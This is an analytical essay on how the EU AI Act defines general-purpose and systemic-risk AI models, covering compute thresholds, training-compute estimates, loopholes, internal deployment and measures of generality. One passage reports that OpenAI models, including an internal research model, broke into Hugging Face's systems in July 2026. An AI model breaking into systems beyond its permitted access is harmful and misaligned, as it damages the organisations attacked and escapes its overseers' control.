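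An absolute definition would name a level of capability and cover every model that reached it. The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues suggests this approach with its examples of dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model would stay in the class as long as it had the capability, and the class would grow as cheaper and smaller models reached the same level. That growth would be right while the capability remained dangerous, but once defences caught up, the law would burden many developers for little benefit. Someone would also have to choose the dangerous capabilities, design a test for each and set the pass mark.

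A relative definition needs no fixed pass mark, but it does require ranking models, and the ranking can change with the capability being tested. Suppose model A is the best at programming and model B the best at biology, while model C is mediocre at both but equals the leaders in translation. If a model must match the leaders in everything, A fails on biology and B on programming, so neither qualifies. If matching them in one respect is enough, C qualifies as well. Averaging scores across tests avoids both results, but the outcome depends on the weight given to each test. The Act also doesn't specify how many models count as "the most advanced", how close a score must be to "match" theirs, or whose tests count as having "recorded" a capability.

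A provider's status depends on its competitors' models, so it cannot resolve these questions by testing its own model more carefully. It needs competitors' results on the same tests under comparable conditions, and a new release by one of them can change its status within days, even if its own model stays the same. Models still in a competitor's laboratory probably don't count towards the frontier, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. The provider's knowledge of its own model is also incomplete, since according to recital 111 the full range of capabilities "could be better understood" after release.

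These questions matter little for models well ahead of the rest. GPT-6 Astra is among the most capable models of its time by any plausible ranking, so it would belong in the upper tier even if its undisclosed training compute were below 10^25 FLOP. The wording is hardest to apply to models somewhat behind the leaders, whose providers most need to know whether their models qualify.

### Carey's criticism and the case for flexibility

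Carey argues that the Act makes this uncertainty a permanent part of the law. The term "systemic risk" comes mainly from finance, where it describes failures that spread through the links between banks, as in 2008. The Act extends it to models' effects on society as a whole, such as effects on democracy, where the possible harms are speculative and diffuse. Carey concludes that the category reflects regulators' lack of knowledge and does not identify any particular danger.

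The law should let people know in advance what it requires of them. A threshold that officials derive from past models and intend to revise gives companies only procedural predictability, meaning they know who will decide and how, but not what the decision will be. Carey borrows a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and calls such provisions "empty" formulas that postpone the real decision. EU fisheries law illustrates how a rule can depend on unsettled science. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that smaller fish would survive, but scientists later came to think that removing the larger fish damaged the genetic stock.

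Carey also criticises the role of model developers in defining "systemic risk". Much of the term's content comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show compliance, and the companies that build the models took part in drafting it. Carey expects risks that engineers can quantify to crowd out others, and notes that the code's third draft moved fundamental-rights risks to a list of optional considerations. The code's content affects what upper-tier providers must do more than which providers are in that tier.

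Carey overstates the case against the definition in two places. He calls high-impact capabilities "recursive" because models have them only by comparison with what models can already do. But an authority that ranked all current models on agreed tests could apply Article 3(64) without already knowing which models have high-impact capabilities, though no such ranking exists. Carey also says that the compute threshold provides no certainty, because models below it can be dangerous and models above it harmless. That is an objection to the threshold's accuracy as a measure of risk, but a company can still usually calculate whether its model is above it.

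Uuk (2026) takes the opposite view in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. He argues that the Act adapted well to a changing technology while it was still a draft, and that legislators deliberately kept detailed obligations out of primary law, leaving them to the Code of Practice. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the Code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. Uuk is at the Future of Life Institute, which had urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI as early as August 2021, so he is defending an outcome that his organisation wanted.

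Uuk's argument works better for duties than for definitions. An evolving code on how to test models can help a provider that knows it is in the upper tier, but not one that is unsure whether it is. Recital 111 shows that the legislators also intended the definition to be flexible. It describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted over time and, after consultation with scientists and others, supplemented with benchmarks and indicators. The legislators therefore did not overlook the problem, but two years after the Act entered into force, Article 51 still contained only the compute figure. Until that changes, Carey's description of a postponed decision fits the capability test well.

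### Research models and models used only inside a company

The exclusion at the end of Article 3(63) is meant to spare a laboratory that trains dozens of experimental models and releases one from having to document them all. Read literally, though, it would conflict with the provider's duty to notify the Commission, which can arise before training has finished. Recital 97 supports a narrower reading, since it refers to models used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. The Code of Practice also calls for providers to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development. A model intended for the market can therefore be subject to obligations before its release.

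A harder case is a model that is past the experimental stage but used only inside the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Developers can use such models for legal or personnel work, or to help build the next generation of models. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The issue became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in, and warns companies not to assume that the Act excludes in-house models.

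On a plain reading of the articles, models that a company uses only internally mostly fall outside the Act. The Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the market, which under the European Commission's text of Article 3 means first supplying it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A separate term, "putting into service", includes a company's own use, but the Act applies it to AI systems, not general-purpose models.

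Pistillo argues that the Act can still reach a model used inside a company through the AI system built around it. To be useful there, a model usually needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system, and the company puts that system into service when it starts using it. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market, so the duties for general-purpose models would apply. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would perversely cover internal systems based on weaker, specialised models but not those based on the most capable ones.

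The same recital contains the main objection. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that models used only internally are generally out of scope unless they fail either condition. The Commission seems to take a similar position, since its guidelines, according to the law firm Freshfields, list some use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market.

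Both sides rely on a recital, which is a weak basis for either argument. The EU's Court of Justice has held that recitals can help to interpret a provision but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that rule against a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research. A company could use it against Pistillo's argument by saying that recital 97 stretches "placing on the market" to cover cases where nothing is supplied to anyone else. Another obstacle is that putting a system into service for one's own use counts only if the use is in the EU. For an American company, Pistillo points to the Act's coverage of systems whose output is used in the EU, for example when staff there work with research results that an internal system produced abroad.

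The Act also exempts models and systems that a provider has built specifically for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". Pistillo reads this narrowly, and the wording supports him, since a general-purpose model that writes code for researchers and also reviews contracts has more than one purpose. The exemption could fit a model that a company built and used only for scientific research, if research aimed at a commercial AI product counts as scientific.

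The most difficult example is a model that a company uses only to develop its next model. Customers do not use it directly, so the company can call the process purely internal. But if the company could not build its next product without the model, a regulator could call it essential for providing that product. The recital does not specify whether "essential" covers only products already on sale or also those in development, and the Act's application to the most advanced internal models may depend on the answer.

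## The presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations

Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. An Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so reaching the threshold in one week would take more than 50,000 of them.

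The threshold measures the computation used to train a model, although the law is concerned with the model's capabilities. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises this as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, since the Act began with a definition of AI systems that did not depend on how they were built. The description is fair, but the negotiators had no agreed measure of capability to use instead.

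### A filter, not a verdict

Heim and Koessler favor compute because it correlates with capability, is easy to measure early, and, in their view, is hard to game. A developer might lower its model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much weaker, but with a given architecture and training algorithm, less compute generally means a worse model. Compute also tracks cost. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million and one of 10^26 roughly $70 million, excluding staff and experiments, so a threshold at this level mostly spares universities and small firms. This protection weakens over time because the number of operations a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. At that pace, the $7 million run would cost less than $2 million after a little over four years.

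Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, for two reasons. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, neither of which can be inferred from the model's properties.

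They propose matching the weight of a duty to the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger duties that are fairly cheap and easy to reverse, such as notifying the regulator and evaluating the model. The evaluation results should then determine which costly safeguards the developer needs. Other regulators already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then studies the site in detail.

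The AI Act follows this advice only in part. Crossing the threshold triggers duties to notify and evaluate, but also to reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler think the Code of Practice can close the gap by having every provider above the threshold look for risks, but varying the required safeguards with the results of the evaluation.

### Two worked estimates

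The formula from the first section, C ≈ 6 × P × D, is easy to apply to two of the test models. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), also gives a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed to process long texts. The result is 4.06 × 10^25, only about 6 per cent higher than the simpler figure.

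The hardware allows a second check. Meta used 16,384 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the usual number format. If the chips achieved 40 per cent of that speed, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, the cluster performed about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and would have needed about 67 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25. That is within the two to four months that leading training runs usually take.

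The Qwen model from which DeepSeek made its distilled model has about 32 billion parameters and had about 18 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is roughly a third of the threshold. Each billion tokens of further training adds about 2 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the total, so DeepSeek's additional training could not plausibly have brought the model near 10^25.

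Neither result depends on the method of estimation, but the method can determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that estimates from hardware and from parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose requiring providers to report both estimates and use their geometric mean, here about 9.5 × 10^24, which leaves the model just below the threshold. Heim and Koessler think the exact method hardly matters because the compute of leading models grows about fourfold each year. Their reasoning holds for a company that is scaling up quickly, but not for one that intends to stay just below the threshold.

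### What counts as training

Article 51(2) refers to "cumulative" computation without defining the term. Recital 111 includes computation used for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model) and fine-tuning.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute, because the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and developers fine-tune the same model many times. The second reason soon weakened. By one estimate, DeepSeek spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute on training after pre-training, mostly to improve its reasoning. Heim is also an author of the later JRC study, which counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries out answers and learns from their scores.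 The study says its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

Erben and colleagues propose to count any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for a good move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and learning from that move took about 10^11. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99 per cent of the computation. The searches count under the proposal because their results were useful mainly to the program learning from them. Failed experiments don't count because they don't affect the released model's parameters.

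The proposal conflicts with recital 111 over synthetic data, as the study acknowledges. It would exclude the compute used to produce data that could also train other models, partly because nobody can attribute that compute fairly. A developer may generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps, and some data sets combine the output of many models whose makers publish no compute figures. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines follow the recital and include synthetic data generation.

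Combining models raises a similar problem. A developer might train ten models with 10^25 operations each and join them in a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts process each input. Their compute adds up to 10^26 operations, but counting only the largest model gives 10^25, which does not exceed the threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer to count only the largest model because joining models adds less capability than the total suggests, but they recognise that a developer could use this rule to hide compute.

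Article 51(2) counts only floating-point operations, but computers can also calculate with whole numbers. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend that the law refer simply to "operations", which would cover both kinds, as the US executive order of October 2023 did. On a literal reading of the Act, a model trained entirely with whole numbers would have no countable compute. No leading developer is known to train this way, but researchers have built models called BitNets that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. For these, the JRC study suggests reducing the six in the formula to as little as 0.16, which would lower the estimate for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B to about 10^24 operations. That correction is doubtful because the study derives it from energy savings, which are not the same as a reduction in the number of operations.

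### Notifying the Commission

The two-week notification period can start before a model meets the condition for the upper tier, as soon as "it becomes known that it will be met". At the speed estimated above, Meta's cluster would pass 10^25 operations after about 18 days. A company that waited until then and used the full two weeks would notify the Commission on day 32 of a 67-day run, with nearly half the training done.

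A company can usually know earlier that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues trace what a developer knows from the time it plans its data centres, up to a year before training, until the run ends. Early plans are too uncertain to justify a notification, and the end of the run is too late for the regulator to prepare. They think the best time to notify is when the developer commits its chips to the run, between a few days and four weeks before training starts. By then the developer has settled the design, the data and the schedule. This approach suits a single large run better than continuous training, where a company keeps updating a model for years and no single decision takes it past the threshold.

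The notification must include the estimated compute and the method used to estimate it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports. Erben and colleagues would also ask for the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the planned training time, so that the Commission can repeat the calculation. A provider would struggle to falsify one figure without contradicting the others. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it.

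Finding undeclared runs is harder. Cloud companies know which customers rent tens of thousands of connected chips, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and the Commission's authority to demand rental records is unclear. The study also suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would be a useful warning sign, but it would also flag honest developers with better methods.

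### Contesting the presumption

To show that its model poses no systemic risk, a provider must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" based on the model's specific characteristics, according to Article 52(2) on the European Commission's page. Heim and Koessler welcome this chance to rebut the presumption because a crude measure will inevitably include some models that turn out to be harmless.

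A company that notifies before training will find the presumption difficult to rebut because it has no model to test. It can only argue from the planned design, forecasts or comparisons with existing models. For example, a developer planning to train an ordinary language model with 2 × 10^25 operations in late 2026 could point out that Llama 3.1 405B took almost twice as many and is now far behind GPT-6 Astra. This is a serious argument because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

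But the article requires the provider to show that its model is an exception in terms of risk. Being behind the leading models may not be enough, especially if the model can still do something dangerous. If most new models just above 10^25 could use the same argument, they would hardly be exceptions. Many successful challenges would suggest that the threshold was in the wrong place.

### Getting more capability from less training compute

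*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that let developers keep or increase a model's capabilities while using less training compute. One of these, extensive fine-tuning, was mainly a gap in the US executive order, because the order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. The other techniques also affect the AI Act. The last column of the table applies the paper's estimates to the EU threshold.

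| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Example at the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reuse, including distillation | Uses an existing model to help train a new one | Up to about 10 times | A model that would have needed 5 × 10^25 needs 5 × 10^24 |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training instead of starting again | 20 to 76 per cent | A model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 needs 9.6 × 10^24 at best |
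| More inference compute | Lets the finished model do far more work on each answer | About 100 times, in exchange for 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer | A model trained with 10^23 performs like one trained with 10^25 |

These figures are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings, and training and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. Still, the larger savings far exceed any error in estimating compute.

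**Distillation and reuse.** The Commission's guidelines let a provider leave the parent model's training compute out of its total for the 10^25 presumption. But according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), they count that compute when determining whether a model is general-purpose, so a distilled version of a general-purpose model is still general-purpose. If so, a distilled model can fall under the Act's basic duties and still escape the presumption.

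Reuse is less of a problem when the new model starts from the old one's parameters. If "cumulative" has its ordinary meaning, the compute used to train those parameters counts too, so a developer that takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and adds another 3 × 10^24 would end up above the threshold. The threshold would still miss a model whose total stays below it but which, because it started from trained parameters, is as capable as a model trained from scratch with compute above the threshold.

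Compute used for reinforcement learning after pre-training counts towards the total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by shifting compute to that stage. But an operation late in training can add much more capability than an early one. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still expect the ranking of models to stay much the same, since the largest models also benefit from these improvements.

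Later evidence casts doubt on that expectation. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train published models, found that GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and more capable. This is probably because OpenAI could gain more by improving a smaller model after pre-training than by pre-training a larger one. If both models exceeded 10^25 operations, the difference in compute did not affect their legal status. But it shows that more compute does not reliably mean more capability, even between successive models from one company.

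Erben and colleagues describe a more extreme version of this as one of two ways compute thresholds could fail. Developers would keep the same pre-trained models for years and make them more capable while barely adding to total compute. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2025 and were more concerned about sudden advances in algorithms. Epoch's estimate is a sign of it, but a single pair of models from one company is weak evidence of a lasting change.

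OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model that improved its answers by working through a problem at length before replying. This computation takes place after training, so it does not count toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take it into account. Erben and colleagues would leave it out of a threshold for model developers, arguing that downstream users decide how much of it to use. That reasoning suits a customer who runs a model a hundred times and picks the best answer, but it is much less convincing for a model like o1, whose developer trained it to reason at length and sells it for that purpose.

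### How many models exceed the threshold

The number of models above the threshold grew quickly. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding it, Inflection-2, and a few others estimated to exceed it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. By the end of December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 in Epoch's database. The number is almost certainly much higher now, since the training compute of notable models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

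It is difficult to say how much higher the total is, because many developers do not disclose their compute and any count has to rely partly on outside estimates. The JRC study used Epoch's data to forecast the total for August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026, and its confidence intervals together run from 25 models to 2,007. A regulator would struggle to plan its staffing from such a forecast.

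According to the study, a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The EU's threshold already covered that many models by the end of 2024, and the study recommends raising it to 10^26. If the threshold stays at 10^25, the presumption will increasingly cover models well behind the frontier, and their providers will have to either accept the extra duties or persuade the Commission that their model is an exception.

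### How far the other routes make up for the errors

Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only one way into the upper tier. Erben and colleagues write that it "does not need to be perfect" because the Commission can designate a model below it. They see this as a reason not to lower the threshold each time developers become more efficient. Lowering it would bring many older models into the tier. Their argument carries some weight because the Joint Research Centre says the project that produced their study informed the Commission's guidelines.

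The reply works fairly well for distillation. A distilled model is usually weaker than its parent and further behind the leading models, so it often doesn't belong in the upper tier under the Act's relative definition, in which case the presumption is right to leave it out. If a distilled model catches up with the leading models, its performance will probably attract attention, and the Commission can test it. Distilled models that are well behind but still dangerous are harder to deal with, because designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A dangerous skill that many models share may not meet that condition.

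The backstop is weaker for reinforcement learning because it acts too late. The main advantage of using compute is that the regulator can get notice before a model exists. If a company trains a leading model with 9 × 10^24 operations, the presumption gives the company no clarity and the Commission no early notice. The company would still have to notify the Commission if the model had high-impact capabilities, but without an agreed test it could plausibly say that it did not know. The Commission would then have to discover the model, evaluate it and decide, perhaps after millions of people had started using it.

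Relying on designation also assumes that the Commission has enough staff to look for capable models below the threshold while handling a growing number of notifications from above it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) argued that efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning were already undermining the threshold, and described the Commission as under-resourced. Designation is reasonable for occasional exceptions, but it would be a poor substitute for the presumption if capable models regularly appeared below 10^25.

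Inference compute is the hardest problem for defenders of the presumption, because designation assumes that a model has a definite level of capability. The same model may be mediocre when it answers at once and rival the leading models when given a thousand times as much computation per answer. To decide whether to designate such a model, the Commission would first have to choose how much computation to allow in the test, and the Act gives no guidance on the amount.

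## Deciding whether a model is general-purpose: the 10^23 criterion and a test of generality

A model can belong to the AI Act's upper tier only if it is a general-purpose AI model. The lower tier carries its own duties, which the Commission has started to enforce. On 29 August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These companies had neither published summaries of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. A recipient that considers its model too specialised for the Act has to argue that the model lacks the "significant generality" required by Article 3(63).

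The Act contains no test of generality. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer an indicator based on training compute and the kind of output a model produces. That year, researchers working for the Joint Research Centre (JRC) proposed measuring what a model can do.

### Function and size in the recitals

Both approaches have some support in the Act's recitals. Recital 97 says the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", in particular its generality and its competence across distinct tasks. Recital 98 says the number of parameters can also indicate generality. It treats a model with at least a billion parameters as general if the developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images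 or video.

Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters that was trained on "a large amount of data" should count as general. A smaller model may still be general, but the recital gives no rule for deciding. "A large amount of data" is as vague as the Parliament's "at scale" was, though BERT is clearly well below the parameter threshold.

### The Commission's criterion

The Commission's guidelines turn recitals 98 and 99 into an indicator with two conditions:

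- The model's training compute is greater than 10^23 FLOP.
- The model can generate language, as text or audio, or can turn text into images or video.

The European Commission considers it not feasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general, because models and their uses vary too much. It also wanted conditions that are simple to check, since many companies have to assess their own models. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so a single threshold can account for both. The Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality and says it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller companies could use.

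The condition on output makes the criterion a better test of generality. A developer can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model that only forecasts the weather, so compute alone is a poor measure of how many things a model can do. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives such a wide range of capabilities. Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that take text as input because they can produce many kinds of visual content. It counts code as text and speech as audio.

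Most of the five test models are easy to classify by these two conditions. BERT meets neither. Llama 3.1 405B used several hundred times the threshold compute, and the distilled DeepSeek model used about 35 times the threshold if we count the training of the Qwen model it started from. GPT-6 Astra generates language, and its undisclosed compute can't plausibly be below 10^23 FLOP, since GPT-4 probably took at least a hundred times that. ESM3 generates proteins, so it doesn't meet the output condition and could qualify only as an exception.

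### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The formula for training compute shows how much data that implies:

10^23 ≈ 6 × 10^9 × D, so D ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

A model with one billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the 15.6 trillion Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 times as many parameters. The Commission describes this level of compute as typical, at the time of writing, of models trained on large amounts of data. But a billion-parameter model trained on five trillion tokens would fall well short of the threshold, although that is surely a large amount of data in the ordinary sense.

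The compute criterion is therefore stricter than the recital it builds on. The Commission gives the example of a 3.8-billion-parameter language model trained with about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This model should count as general under recital 98, since it has almost four times the required parameters and a thousand times as many training tokens as BERT, but it falls below the compute threshold.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft would have covered this model. Pinsent Masons reported that the draft presumed a model was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^22 FLOP and could generate text or images. For a model with a billion parameters, 10^22 FLOP corresponds to about 1.7 trillion tokens, which fits the recital better.

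The Commission explains the change in a footnote. Several of the draft's reference examples were trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but non-commercial groups, such as university laboratories, had built them purely for research, so the Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. This is a sensible reason for not burdening academics, but it has little to do with generality, because a model can do the same tasks whether a university or a company trained it. The higher figure also benefits companies that sell models of that size.

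The Commission was also more dismissive of capability tests in the draft. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to classify models reliably. In the final guidelines, the Commission leaves open the possibility of taking benchmarks into account later.

The 2025 text of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* still appears to be current. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update from the summer of 2026, dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake rather than a sign of a revision. The 2025 text is dated 18 July 2025, exactly a year earlier, and the update mentions no change in content.

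### Exceptions above and below the threshold

The criterion is only indicative, so a model can meet it and still fall outside the Act, or fall inside without meeting it. The Commission illustrates the first possibility with several specialised models, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. It concludes that they fall outside the Act, but in each case it assumes that the model can competently perform only the narrow task described.

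| Example | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | Yes | Likely |
| Model that turns text into speech | Yes | No |
| Model that generates music from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No |
| Model that generates sound effects and some incoherent speech | Yes | No |
| Model that increases the resolution of images | Yes, according to the Commission | No |
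| Model that plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Model that forecasts the weather | No | No |

The Commission's image example seems mistaken. The criterion covers models that turn text into images, but a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The example may be left over from the draft, which covered any model that could generate images. The error doesn't change the result, but it matters for a company that relies on the examples to understand the criterion.

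The narrow models in this table are easy to classify because each does one job. A model that handles only programming would be much harder. It generates text and could easily exceed 10^23 FLOP, but the guidelines don't settle whether writing a website, finding a security flaw and translating old code are distinct tasks or versions of the same one. BloombergGPT, a language model built for finance, is hard to classify for the same reason.

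The Commission gives no example of the opposite exception, a model that is general despite being below the threshold. The 3.8-billion-parameter model would be a natural candidate. Its provider has to decide whether it competently performs a wide range of tasks, the same open-ended wording that the criterion was supposed to make workable. As training methods improve, more models will probably fall into this group unless the Commission lowers the threshold.

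Smaller versions of large models are a partial exception to this problem, because the original model's compute counts towards the 10^23 figure. Technology's Legal Edge interprets the guidelines as applying this rule to quantised models as well as distilled ones. Quantising means storing the parameters less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. On this reading, a quantised version of a general-purpose model does not leave the lower tier just because making it took little computation.

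### Modified models and the one-third rule

Many companies take an existing model and train it further, for example on medical records or legal texts. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a guide from the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, and expects a significant change when the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

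If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* sets out. The table applies both versions of the rule, using the compute estimates from the previous section.

| Original model | Original training compute (FLOP) | Compute above which the modifier becomes a provider (FLOP) |
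|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 1.3 × 10^25 |
| The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 3.5 × 10^24 | About 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Unknown compute, with systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Unknown compute, without systemic risk | Unknown | About 3.3 × 10^22 |

These thresholds are high. A company modifying Llama 3.1 405B could use more than 10^25 FLOP, enough to put a new model in the upper tier, without becoming a provider. If five companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original compute, the total would be two and a half times the original, and none of them would have exceeded the threshold.

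The fallback figures can be much lower. For the Qwen model, a company that knew nothing about the original compute would become a provider at about 3 per cent of the amount that applies to a company with a good estimate. This helps prevent companies from avoiding a provider's duties by claiming not to know the original compute, but a developer's secrecy about compute can also create duties for its customers.

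Under the rule, DeepSeek is probably not responsible for the distilled model as the provider of a new model. To reach a third of the original compute, it would have had to train the Qwen model on about six trillion more tokens, and it almost certainly used far fewer. The answer could change if the Commission added the compute used to train R1, as it apparently does when deciding whether a distilled model is general-purpose.

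According to the European Commission, a company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only the changes it made and the new training data. If the original model has high-impact capabilities, a company that exceeds the one-third mark must also notify the Commission.

### Measuring generality directly

The alternative to a compute-based indicator is to examine the finished model. In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, an external study for the JRC, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to make the functional approach of recital 97 measurable. They wanted a procedure that is easy to apply, hard to manipulate and likely to remain useful for about two years.

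They replace "a wide range of distinct tasks" with a small number of mental abilities that many tasks draw on. Their starting point is a list of 14 abilities, which earlier researchers derived partly from the psychology of human intelligence. They select four domains:

- Attention and search is the ability to find the relevant items in a stream of information.
- Comprehension and expression covers understanding ideas and putting them into words or another form.
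- Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction is the ability to generalise from examples or instructions.
- Quantitative and logical reasoning covers working with numbers and drawing conclusions from premises.

Burden and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of domains could be defensible. They leave out physical interaction with the world, which is reasonable because many demanding tasks don't need it. They also leave out planning, which is harder to justify now that companies sell models to carry out long series of actions. A model could pass in all four domains and still be poor at that work.

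The procedure first excludes models that can't take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, as speech or through examples. BERT would almost certainly drop out here. The remaining models take a set of tests called ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, which contains more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The scoring has five steps:

1. A language model uses written instructions to rate how much each question demands in each domain. A question about train timetables might need little attention and search but a lot of reasoning. Human reviewers have checked the reliability of these ratings.
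2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each domain, the evaluators group the questions by level of demand and calculate the share that the model answers correctly. At each level they discard questions that demand more than that level in another domain. Otherwise, a difficult text could make a model look bad at simple arithmetic.
4. The model's ability in the domain is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If it solves 80 per cent of the reasoning questions at level 2, 65 per cent at level 3, 50 per cent at level 4 and 20 per cent at level 5, its score for reasoning is 4.
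5. The evaluators combine the domain scores, for example by taking their average.

This is a better measure than average accuracy on a collection of benchmarks. The meaning of a 70 per cent result depends on how hard the test is and how many marks random guessing would earn. The ADeLe scores keep the same meaning when evaluators replace the questions, and they help to predict how a model will do on tasks it has not seen. Burden and colleagues report that, given one task a model will solve and one it will fail, the predictions routinely rank the two correctly at least 85 per cent of the time.

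The Commission normally treats a large text-to-image model as general-purpose, but under the JRC proposal the model would have to demonstrate abilities such as logical reasoning through the pictures it generates. Evaluators would need a test designed for this. Burden and colleagues accept that some kinds of output may be too limited for a model to show any such ability.

### What different cut-offs would do

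Burden and colleagues tested 15 models but did not recommend a final cut-off, leaving that choice to the authorities. Some of their results show that the choice makes a great difference.

| Model | Mean score | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
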